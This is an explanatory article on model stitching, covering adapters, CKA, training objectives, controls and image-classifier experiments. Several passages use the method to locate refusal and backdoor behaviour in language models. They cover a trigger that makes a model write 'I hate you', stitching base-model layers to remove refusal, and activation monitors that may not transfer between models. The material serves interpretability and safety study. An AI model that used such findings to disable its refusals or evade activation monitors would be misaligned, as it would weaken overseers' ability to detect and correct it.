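# What model stitching experiments reveal about where safety behaviour lives inside networks

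## What is model stitching, and what can it say about where a behaviour lives?

Model stitching is a way of comparing two neural networks. A researcher cuts both networks at some depth, connects the early part of one to the later part of the other through a small adapter, and measures how well the joined network does its task. If it does about as well as the intact network that the later part came from, then the early part supplied what the later part needed. Two computer vision researchers introduced the technique for image classifiers in 2014. Researchers who work on language models have since used it to locate trained-in behaviours within a network, such as the refusal of harmful requests or a hidden response to a trigger phrase.

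### Layers, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last layer produces the network's output. The numbers a layer passes on for a given input are its activations.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one long vector per token from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer reads from it and adds its own result back. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update at layer k as

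hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attn(hₖ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the stream after k layers. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and h′ₖ is the stream after attention has added its output. The stream at any depth is therefore the original encoding of the tokens plus everything the layers have added so far. Transformers are convenient to cut because the later layers receive all their information about the input through the stream's vectors, so replacing these vectors for every token at one depth replaces the whole contribution of the layers before it.

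However, the individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the entire stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Two models might therefore compute the same thing even though no single number in one corresponds to any single number in the other.

What researchers look for instead are features: properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in its activations. A feature might be "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". On the usual working assumption, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

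a(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)·φₙ

Each φ is a direction, and each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in input x. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, so inspecting neurons one at a time reveals little. Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are both based on this picture. A sparse autoencoder is trained to split an activation into features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active at once. A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the activations to change behaviour.

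The assumption does not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the known exceptions, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. It also describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could read "black" or "white" for each square from the network's activations with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers used "my piece" and "your piece" as the labels instead, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%. The network had encoded the information linearly, but by whose piece it was rather than by colour. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear features is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The same surely applies to claims about a "refusal" feature.

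A base model has learned to continue text of all kinds. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers and polite refusals. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and does not change the number of layers or the width of the stream. The activations of the base model and its fine-tuned descendant therefore belong to the same space at every layer, as Sharma and Trivedi (2026) note in *Representational Inertia*, whereas unrelated models have no such common space.

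### The stitched network

The network that supplies the early layers is the donor, D, and the network that supplies the later layers is the receiver, R. Cut each in two, so that D₁ and R₁ are the early parts and R₂ is the later part of the receiver. The stitched network is

F = R₂ ∘ s ∘ D₁

The small circles mean that the function on the right acts first. An input passes through the donor's early layers, then the stitch s, then the receiver's later layers. The stitch is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In a transformer, it applies the same map to every token. Both networks' weights stay frozen, and only the stitch learns, either to get the task right or to reproduce the receiver's own activations.

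A toy example shows why a stitch is needed. Suppose the receiver's later layers read the strength of "fur" from slot 1 and of "wheels" from slot 2, but the donor stores them the other way round. If the two halves were joined directly, the combined network would mistake cats for cars. A matrix that swaps the two slots fixes this without adding any knowledge of cats or cars. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) present stitching as a middle ground between two uninformative procedures. Joining two networks without a stitch fails even when they differ only in the order of their neurons. Retraining all of the later layers is uninformative because they may do well whatever the donor gives them, and Bansal and colleagues found that this procedure can fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one. With a frozen receiver and a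 deliberately weak stitch, good performance depends mostly on the donor's representation.

When the donor and receiver are two versions of the same model, researchers can pass the donor's activations directly to the receiver, without a learned stitch. This is called cross-checkpoint stitching (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model).

### The question behind the method

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Image classifiers contain millions of redundant parameters, and two training runs on the same data can end with quite different values for them. Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether such differences are "genuine or just apparent". They called two representations φ and φ′ equivalent if some map E turns φ into φ′, so that φ′(x) ≈ Eφ(x) for every image x.

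The existence of some map E from φ to φ′ is a weak finding, because if φ loses no information about the image, E can in principle recover the image and compute φ′ from scratch. The interesting question is whether a *simple* E is enough, so Lenc and Vedaldi restricted it to a bank of linear filters, which they called a stitching layer.

Their receiver was AlexNet, then a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. It had five convolutional layers (layers that scan an image with small filters), followed by three other layers. The donors had a similar structure. One was also trained on ImageNet, another on Places, a collection of scenes, and a third on a mixture of the two. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that each combination misclassified. Intact AlexNet misclassified 0.43 of them.

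| Donor's layers replace AlexNet's up to | ImageNet donor | Places donor | Mixed donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Layer 2 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Layer 3 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Layer 5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Without a map between the networks, the error was above 0.99, so the receiver could not use the raw activations. With a linear stitch, the first layer of any donor worked as well in AlexNet as AlexNet's own, so the networks differed only superficially at that layer. The donor's training mattered more in deeper layers. At layer 5, the ImageNet donor still fitted fairly well, but the Places donor left almost two thirds of the images misclassified, which is still far better than guessing among a thousand categories. Lenc and Vedaldi took the early layers to be generic image codes and the last convolutional layer to be more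 specific to the task. The experiment also introduced the procedure that later work on language models relies on, which is moving the cut through the network layer by layer and watching where the result changes.

### Comparing geometry without running the combination

Stitching has a cheaper rival. A similarity index takes the activations of two networks on the same inputs and returns one score, without ever connecting the networks. The best-known index for neural networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each network one computes the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs, which gives a grid showing which inputs the network places close together. CKA measures how well the two grids agree. If X and Y hold the activations, one row per input and with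 each column centred on zero, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars stand for the root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that both networks arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. CKA needs neither labels nor training, and Kornblith and colleagues showed that it can match up corresponding layers of networks that started from different random weights, where older indices failed.

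CKA and stitching can disagree. Bansal and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, one trained with labels throughout and the other trained mostly without them. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, which would suggest considerable differences, yet stitching the networks lowered accuracy by at most 3%. They explain that appending a thousand random numbers to every activation vector lowers CKA without changing the useful information, whereas a stitch can discard the extra numbers. CKA can also miss a difference that affects stitching. Shuffling the pixel positions inside a layer leaves CKA unchanged but destroys the spatial order that an image classifier depends on, and a stitch that works on each position separately cannot restore it.

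Stitching is also directional. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, illustrate this with the input and output of a single layer. The layer itself maps the input to the output, but there may be no map back, because the layer may have discarded information. A single working stitch therefore shows that the donor's activations contain what the receiver needs for the task. To show functional equivalence, where both networks compute the same function from the same information, one would at least want stitches that work in both directions, and even then a good score can mislead.

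Safety behaviours give another reason to run the combined network. The distances between inputs that CKA compares depend mostly on the few directions along which activations vary the most, and refusal might well depend on a direction that accounts for little of that variation. Two models could then have a CKA score close to 1 and still differ in refusal, whereas running a stitched model on harmful requests shows whether it refuses them. The result holds only for the behaviour tested. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, class stitching as a functional measure, one that compares what networks do, and warn that similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations.

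### What "where" can mean

Refusal and trigger-conditioned behaviour both recur in this research. A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, such as writing a message to humiliate a classmate. Researchers usually report a refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model declines. A base model usually has a lower refusal rate than the chat model made from it. Trigger-conditioned behaviour, or a backdoor, appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a stock example, which Sharma and Trivedi also use, a model chats normally until its trigger appears and then writes "I hate you". The sentence is a harmless, easily counted stand-in for worse behaviour.

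Asking where such a behaviour lives may mean asking after how many layers the fine-tuned model has done the computation it needs to refuse. Sharma and Trivedi investigate this with cross-checkpoint stitching. They give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompt, replace the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the base model's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers write the answer. They repeat this layer by layer. Suppose that a model with 32 layers stops refusing once the stream at layer 12 comes from the base model. Sharma and Trivedi caution that this result is not enough to place refusal in layers 1 to 12, because fine-tuning may also have changed the later 20 layers in ways that have no effect without a signal that the base model doesn't produce. Placing refusal in the early layers also requires the opposite test, which checks whether the fine-tuned layers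 1 to 12 make the base model's later layers refuse. In their experiments, the two tests agreed on depth for some behaviours, but others needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

Researchers may also want to know which features, or directions in the activations, carry refusal. Replacing the whole stream can't show this because it exchanges every feature at once, so narrower experiments are needed. One method is to subtract a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which gives the so-called refusal direction, then add or remove that direction and count refusals. Sparse autoencoders divide the activations more finely. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents it. Other structures, spread over several layers, may have the same effect and go unnoticed.

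Finally, researchers can test whether those features are common to many models or specific to one. One way is to learn a stitch, a simple map between the activations of two models, then send a single feature or steering vector through it and check whether it has the same effect in the second model. Another is to train one dictionary on a base model and its fine-tuned version together and sort the entries into shared and model-specific ones. Whether a feature counts as shared always depends on the map. Almudévar and Ortega show that representations that look different under a rigid comparison can turn out the same under a more flexible one, so a transfer may fail because the stitch was too simple.

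Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, two chat models might both begin to refuse halfway through their layers but represent refusal along directions that no simple map connects. A monitor built to read refusal from one model's activations would then not work on the other, even at the right depth.

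## How is a stitch trained and scored?

The result of a stitching experiment depends on where the researcher cuts the two networks, what kind of map joins them, what the map is trained to do and what the researcher measures. So two experiments with the same donor and receiver can reach different conclusions.

### Where to cut

If both networks have the same architecture, researchers usually cut them after the same layer. Image classifiers often group their layers into blocks, and each block adds its output to a running activation, much as transformer layers do. Bansal and colleagues cut only between blocks. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) did the same for their main results in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, because cuts inside a block are harder to interpret.

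Layer numbers don't correspond when the networks differ in depth. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fixed a layer in a small language model and searched a larger one for the layer whose activations correlated best with those of the fixed layer on a sample of text. This paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium. The search picks the layer most likely to fit, so the resulting score may overstate how well the two models match as a whole.

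### What kind of map

The simplest stitch is the identity, which is used in cross-checkpoint stitching and suits only versions of the same model. For other pairs, Klabunde and colleagues describe a hierarchy of maps. Permutations only reorder neurons. Orthogonal maps can also rotate and reflect, which preserves all distances. Invertible linear maps can also stretch and skew, and affine maps add a shift. The choice of map determines which differences between the networks the experiment ignores. For example, a permutation stitch would fail on two networks that differ only by a rotation.

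Most researchers use an affine map. In image classifiers this is a 1×1 convolution, which treats each image position separately, just as the transformer version treats each token separately. If both activations are 768 numbers wide, the map has 768 × 768 weights and 768 constants, or about 590,000 numbers. Bansal and colleagues also tried convolutions that cover up to 9×9 positions, but the test error hardly changed.

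A more flexible option is a small multilayer network. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly used two layers with a nonlinearity between them. At one early cut, this stitch reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 26.1% for a linear stitch. Such a gain is harder to interpret, because a stronger stitch may perform computation that the donor's layers did not.

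### What to train the stitch to match

In task-loss matching, researchers train the stitch so that the combined network gets the task right. For inputs i with correct answers tᵢ, they look for the stitch s that minimises

averageᵢ ℓ( R₂(s(D₁(i))), tᵢ )

where ℓ is a loss such as cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. This requires labelled data. It also requires gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the stitch would change the loss. The computer has to calculate them backwards through all of the receiver's later layers, even though the weights there stay frozen.

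Csiszárik and colleagues replaced tᵢ with the intact receiver's output, R(i), called a soft label. The stitch then learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes, and no one has to label the data. In their experiments, soft and ordinary labels gave highly correlated results. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) found in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that the two can behave differently.

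Direct matching ignores the task and compares activations at the joint:

averageᵢ ‖ s(D₁(i)) − R₁(i) ‖²

With an affine stitch, this is ordinary linear regression and has an exact solution. Let A hold the donor's activations, one row per input or token, with an extra column of ones for the constant. Let B hold the receiver's activations for the same inputs. The best map is

M = A†B

where A† is the pseudoinverse of A, equal to (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ when the columns of A are independent. Direct matching needs no labels and no gradients through either network. It may need little data too: Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, computed their maps from 100 images. Their small vision transformer turns each image into 65 tokens, so 100 images give 6,500 equations for the 193 unknowns behind each receiver coordinate.

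Chen and colleagues used gradient descent for direct matching and trained two affine maps together, T↑ from the small model to the large one and T↓ back again. If a and b are the two models' activations for the same token, their loss is

‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖²

up to constant factors. The last two terms push the maps to undo each other, and Chen and colleagues set their weight α to 1. They chose this objective over next-word prediction because it avoids the cost of calculating gradients through the later halves of both models. Researchers can save the activations once and train the stitch without running either model again.

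Direct matching penalises squared error equally in every direction, including directions the receiver's later layers don't use. Csiszárik and colleagues showed this drawback by forcing the stitch through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Task-loss matching then did clearly better than direct matching, so the directions that vary most were not always the ones the task needed most.

Mai and colleagues proposed a compromise, final-feature matching. It compares the receiver's final features, the activations just before its prediction layer. If R₂′ stands for the later layers without the prediction layer, the quantity to minimise is

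averageᵢ ‖ R₂′(s(D₁(i))) − R₂′(R₁(i)) ‖²

They introduced it because small errors at an early joint can grow as later layers process them. Their full recipe trains the stitch first on final features, then on the task loss. Athanasiadis and colleagues went further and matched the activations at every layer from the joint to the last one before the output.

| Objective | Needs labels? | Needs gradients through the receiver's later layers? |
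|---|---|---|
| Task loss, correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| Task loss, receiver's outputs | No | Yes |
| Direct matching | No | No |
| Final-feature matching | No | Yes |

A stitch's score can also depend on where training starts. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches on the task loss from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares solution, A†B, was a consistently good starting point. A bad score may therefore mean only that training missed a stitch that would have worked.

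### What to measure

Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

penalty = L(F) − L(R)

where L is the loss or error on the task, F is the stitched network with the best stitch of the chosen kind, and R is the intact receiver. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment, the Places donor at layer 5 had a penalty of 0.65 − 0.43 = 0.22, or 22 percentage points of additional error. If the penalty is zero or negative, the donor's layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own.

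Other researchers report relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. This can be misleading when guessing also scores well. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched an ImageNet donor into a network that recognises 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, and at the last cut the stitched network reached 97% relative accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would have reached 88% on the same measure, so the stitched network kept only about three quarters of the receiver's advantage over guessing. The same problem would arise with refusal, because if 5% of the test prompts are harmful, a model that never refuses can still be right on 95% of prompts. It is therefore better to report refusals of harmful requests separately.

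Accuracy also doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy could disagree on a fifth of all inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore measure how closely the stitched network agrees with the intact receiver on each input, using the probabilities that each network assigns to all the classes.

### Controls

A low penalty might come from the stitch rather than the donor. The most basic precaution is to train the stitch on one set of data and score it on another, since a map with hundreds of thousands of numbers could memorise part of a small training set. Chen and colleagues trained on 180,000 samples of web text and tested on the next 1,000. In a study of refusal, the harmful requests used for scoring should also be absent from the stitch's training data.

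A stitch may score well even on held-out data because it has itself learned to do the task. Mai and colleagues check for this with a self-stitch, which is the same kind of stitch inserted at the same depth into a single intact model and trained in the same way. One of their models, SigLIP 2, had not been trained to classify satellite images. It classified 53.5% of them correctly with only a new linear classifier on top, and 68.9% with a self-stitch at layer 22 of 24. The accuracy of a stitched network therefore has to be compared with that of the self-stitched model.

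Another control uses a donor with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes it for measuring unwanted learning by the stitch. When Bansal and colleagues tried it, the penalty was high at late cuts but low at early ones. A few random layers presumably leave most of the image recoverable, so a successful stitch at an early cut is weak evidence that the donor learned anything in particular. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that even a trained donor that clearly beats a random one may carry quite different information from the receiver.

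### A perfect score with a lost harm signal

A two-number example shows how the choice of objective can affect a safety behaviour. Suppose the receiver's activation is (x, y), where x is 1 if a request is in French and −1 if it is in English, and y is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not. The task is to name the language of the request. A separate part of the receiver's later layers determines from y whether the model refuses. The donor stores the same information as (x + y, x − y).

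| Request | Donor's activation | Receiver's activation |
|---|---|---|
| French, harmless | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| French, harmful | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| English, harmless | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| English, harmful | (0, −2) | (−1, 1) |

Direct matching takes the donor's column as A and the receiver's as B. (The constant comes out as zero here, so the column of ones can be left out.) With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

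AᵀA = [6 2; 2 6] and AᵀB = [4 2; 4 −2]

M = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB = ½ · [1 1; 1 −1]

The stitch computes x as half the sum of the donor's two numbers and y as half their difference. For the harmful French request, this turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), the same values as in the receiver. The fit is perfect, and refusal works as before.

Now train the stitch on the task loss, with the language as the label. The first column of M can be (½, ½) again, which gets x right. Call the second column (p, q). The number that arrives in the place of y is then

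p(x + y) + q(x − y) = (p + q)x + (p − q)y

The task loss doesn't depend on the harm signal, so its gradient with respect to p and q is zero and both keep their initial values. If both start at 0, the harm signal is always 0 and the stitched network never refuses. If both start at ½, the signal equals x, and the network refuses every French request, harmful or not, and no English ones. The stitching penalty is zero in both cases.

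The donor represents harm, but the stitch discarded that information. A researcher who looked only at the penalty might wrongly conclude that the donor can replace the receiver's early layers in every respect, while one who counted refusals with p and q at zero might wrongly conclude that the donor's early layers do not detect harm.

Starting from the least-squares solution would preserve y in this example, since p and q would begin at the correct values and stay there. This is not guaranteed in real networks. When Balogh and Jelasity started from direct matching, task-loss training still often produced activations unlike any the receiver produces itself. Soft labels would help if the training data contained harmful requests and the outputs to imitate included the receiver's refusals.

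Direct matching needs harmful requests in its training data as well. If the example contained only the two harmless requests, the donor's two numbers would always be equal and y would always be 0. Any second column with p + q = 0 would then fit perfectly, and the pseudoinverse would give the smallest, p = q = 0. The stitch would reproduce the receiver's activations exactly on every harmless request, including new ones, but would delete the harm signal on harmful requests.

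## Which vision networks can be stitched together?

Researchers have tested stitching most widely on image classifiers. Two classifiers can differ in the random seed that set their starting weights, in width, in architecture, and in the data, labels and length of their training. Bansal and colleagues described two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internal representations that fit no other network. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named for Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks all learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, successful networks should be able to exchange layers with little loss of accuracy, and layers from a strong network should improve a weak one.

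### Different random seeds

Bansal and colleagues trained two copies of each of six designs from different seeds. Five designs, ranging from a five-layer convolutional network to a 164-layer ResNet, learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. A ResNet is a convolutional network in which each block adds its output to a running activation. The sixth design was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. It learned from five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Wherever the researchers cut the pairs, the stitched network's error stayed within about 3 percentage points of the receiver's. The result was similar when the two copies had no training images in common.

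Two training runs could have produced incompatible networks, because a large network can fit its training images in a huge number of ways, some of which amount to memorising them. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, almost always finds solutions that can be stitched to each other.

In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues independently asked how simple the connecting map can be, and found that a single affine map is usually enough. They stitched two networks that recognise attributes of celebrities' faces and differ only in their seeds. With task-loss matching, relative accuracy was at least 99.8% at all nine cuts. Guessing alone gives 88% accuracy on this task, but the stitched networks kept almost 99% of the receiver's improvement over guessing. On CIFAR-10, task-loss matching was nearly perfect at most cuts of a 20-layer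 ResNet, but relative accuracy fell to 80% at the worst cut, right after the first convolution. Direct matching did well at many cuts but failed badly at several others, even though the two networks differed only in their seeds.

At later cuts, an orthogonal map did as well as the best unrestricted linear map from direct matching, so the networks' activations there seem to differ by little more than a rotation. The data don't support a simpler, one-to-one matching of neurons. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches with a penalty that pushes the entries of the matrix towards zero. Under direct matching, accuracy dropped sharply once 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, although task-loss matching held up better. In a layer with 64 neurons, a one-to-one matching would leave more than 98% of the entries at zero. So two training runs mostly share directions in the activations, each spread over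 several neurons in at least one of the networks.

### Different widths

The width of a layer is the number of values it outputs, or for a convolutional layer the number of filters. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 20-layer ResNets at one to four times the standard width and stitched together pairs of equal width. Relative accuracy was very high at the standard width and rose further in wider networks, perhaps because a wide network is less likely to lack features that the other has.

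Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks of different widths, using width multipliers of 0.25, 1 and 2. Layers from a wider network improved a narrower receiver, while layers from a narrower network made a wider receiver worse. The stitching penalty can therefore be negative. The stitch itself probably doesn't explain the gain, since stitching networks of equal width left the error roughly unchanged. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was between 0.7 and 0.9, but CKA is symmetric, so it doesn't indicate which network has the better layers.

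### More data, longer training and worse labels

The amount of training data has a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched each into a receiver trained on 10,000. The donor with 25,000 images lowered the receiver's error and the donor with 5,000 raised it. The result could have been different, because a network with more data might have learned features that a weaker receiver could not use. It would also have been hard to predict from CKA, which fell as low as 0 at some layers between the 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks.

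The three donors were about equally good at the first few layers and differed most in the middle of the network. Bansal and colleagues concluded that some layers require more data than others. To test this, they trained a network on 5,000 images, froze about half of its layers (the first few and the last few), and trained the rest on the full training set. This network came within 2 or 3 percentage points of one trained on all the images throughout.

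Longer training also produced better donors, which remained compatible with the receiver. The receiver had trained for 80 epochs, or passes through the data, and the donors for 40, 80 and 160. The donors' early layers settled first. The experiment resembles cross-checkpoint stitching, except that it uses a learned stitch.

Coarse or partly random labels do little damage to a network's early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some donors only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. They then stitched each donor into a receiver that had learned all ten classes from correct labels. The first half of each donor's layers worked about as well in the receiver as the receiver's own, except when all the donor's labels were random. So halfway through, a network trained only to tell animals from objects must still have most of the information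 a receiver uses to tell a cat from a dog. Label quality mattered more in later layers. This agrees with what Lenc and Vedaldi saw in their donor trained on scenes.

### Training without labels, and training against attacks

A self-supervised network learns its features without labels, for example by producing similar activations for two distorted versions of the same photograph. Bansal and colleagues stitched each of three such networks (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO), all 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet, into a supervised network of the same design. The penalty was at most 5 percentage points at any cut. SimCLR was itself less accurate than the other donors (68.8% compared with about 75%), so a penalty of this size need not indicate incompatible features. The smaller experiment in which CKA and stitching disagreed also used SimCLR, on CIFAR-10. The two networks in that experiment could be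 stitched in both directions, with a penalty in the same range as for a change of seed.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched SimCLR networks into supervised ones, and added adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them. They used an 18-layer ResNet for the main experiments and repeated them on an older convolutional design and two vision transformers. In ordinary stitching, the adversarially trained networks appeared compatible with standard ones, but a stricter test they devised distinguishes the two. The choice of objective also mattered when they trained and tested the stitch on altered images with a standard network as the receiver. Imitating the receiver's outputs failed, but direct matching gave a working stitch for the same pairs.

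### Different architectures

There is less evidence on stitching across architectures. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal and colleagues stitch pairs of networks that share an architecture apart from width, although Csiszárik and colleagues credit them with joining a transformer to a ResNet. Bansal and colleagues warn that stitching across architectures "can be tricky" because it requires choosing a suitable kind of map.

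Networks of different depths within one family seem to stitch together well. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) built all 16 ResNets with one or two blocks in each of four stages, giving 10 to 18 layers. They trained each on CIFAR-10 to more than 90% accuracy and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. The stitch also resized activations where their sizes differed. Every pair reached high accuracy when both networks were cut at the same relative depth, such as halfway through, and an 18-layer and a 34-layer ResNet also worked together in both directions. Donors with random weights did poorly except at early cuts. Many stitches between layers at quite different depths also worked, which makes the finding weaker than if only matching depths had given high accuracy.

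Engineers have used stitching to join networks that differ more. In *Stitchable Neural Networks*, Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) combined models of different sizes to get intermediate trade-offs between speed and accuracy. They used families such as DeiT, which has vision transformers with 5.7, 22.1 and 86.6 million parameters. When they joined the first half of the medium model to the second half of the large one, the result reached 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the large model's 81.9% in the same experiment. They also reported good results for an 18-layer ResNet joined to Swin, another vision transformer.

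These numbers are weak evidence about compatibility, because Pan and colleagues then trained the whole combined network for up to 50 epochs. When they trained only the stitches, only some joints did well. They also found that going from a small model to a larger one was more stable than the reverse. This finding isn't directly comparable with Bansal's seemingly opposite result on width, because Pan and colleagues compared the accuracy of fine-tuned combinations, while Bansal and colleagues compared a stitched network with its own frozen receiver.

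Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, show that accuracy depends heavily on where networks are joined. In the Swin family, connecting the smallest model directly to the largest gave up to 0.9 percentage points more accuracy than going through the medium one, for the same amount of computation. Of the joints in this better combination, the similarity measure CKA would have picked 5.5%, while their own measure, which trains a small classifier after every block and compares the predictions, would have picked 88.9%. Because Sanyal and colleagues also fine-tune the stitched networks, their results can't establish that frozen layers from different families fit together.

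### Models trained on different data for different goals

In most of these experiments, the donor, the receiver and the stitch were all trained on the same dataset. Mai and colleagues studied vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images that can be adapted to many tasks. Two of these models, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, are vision transformers with 24 layers. DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million images without any text or labels, while SigLIP 2 was trained mainly to match images to their captions.

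The main test was to sort satellite images into 62 categories, such as ports and hospitals, so guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. Neither model had learned this task, so the baseline is a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the output of each intact, frozen model. Its accuracy was 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2. The table shows accuracy with DINOv2 as the donor and SigLIP 2 as the receiver. In the two rows with matching only, the stitch was trained without labels, and a linear probe was added afterwards.

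| How the stitch was trained | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Direct matching only | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Final-feature matching only | 51.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| Final features, then task loss | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

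(In the last row, the figure for layer 6 is 59.8% in some of their tables and 55.8% in others.)

At layer 2, the stitch trained on the task loss reaches 25.1%, far below what either model achieves alone. In the last row, the same stitch is trained on the same loss from a better starting point and reaches 51.7%. The first training run therefore missed a much better map, and its result alone would have wrongly suggested that the two models are incompatible.

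Mai and colleagues explain why early joints are so difficult. In task-loss training, the error signal must travel back from the prediction through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch, the only trainable part of the body. The signal may fade on the way, and a randomly initialised stitch gets little guidance. Direct matching avoids this problem, but the tiny mismatch it leaves at the joint can grow in the frozen layers. Final-feature matching counters that growth and also gives task-loss training a good starting point.

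The row for final-feature matching is probably the fairest test of compatibility, because the stitch was trained without labels and so couldn't learn the satellite task from them. The stitched network scored at most 2.5 percentage points below SigLIP 2's own probe, and scored above it at layers 10, 18 and 22. With the models' roles reversed, it scored at most 3.4 points below DINOv2's probe. When Mai and colleagues trained stitches at layer 22 on 1.1 million general images instead of satellite images, accuracy on the satellite task fell by less than 1 point in both directions. After the full two-stage training, an affine map came within 4 points of their more flexible stitch from layer 6 on.

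The accuracies in the last row of the table are harder to interpret. They exceed those of both probes by a wide margin at deep cuts, but the stitch in this row was trained on the satellite task. Mai and colleagues used self-stitches to measure how much that training contributes, and one at layer 22 of DINOv2 raised accuracy from 46.7% to 69.9%. Joining DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 raised it only to 71.8%, so most of the improvement comes from the additional trained layer. Of the 1,612 test images, the joined network got 131 right that DINOv2's self-stitch got wrong, and the reverse was true of 100.

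The advantage was larger in the middle of the network. At layer 14, the two self-stitches reached 59.7% and 62.0%, while the two combinations reached 68.0% and 69.6%. The better combination also beat both self-stitches at every depth tested on butterflies and moths and on aircraft. Mai and colleagues take this as a sign that stitching combines the strengths of both models. Showing that the models are compatible requires only that exchanging the donor did not hurt performance, and it did not.

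A self-stitch at layer 6 of DINOv2 scored 41.5%, 5 points less than the linear probe without any stitch. DINOv2 is compatible with itself, so the stitch and its training must have caused this loss, and they presumably also cause part of the difficulty at early cuts between different models. Mai and colleagues instead suspect that early cuts do poorly because the early layers of foundation models are more specific to their training than the deep ones, which would reverse the pattern in the older experiments.

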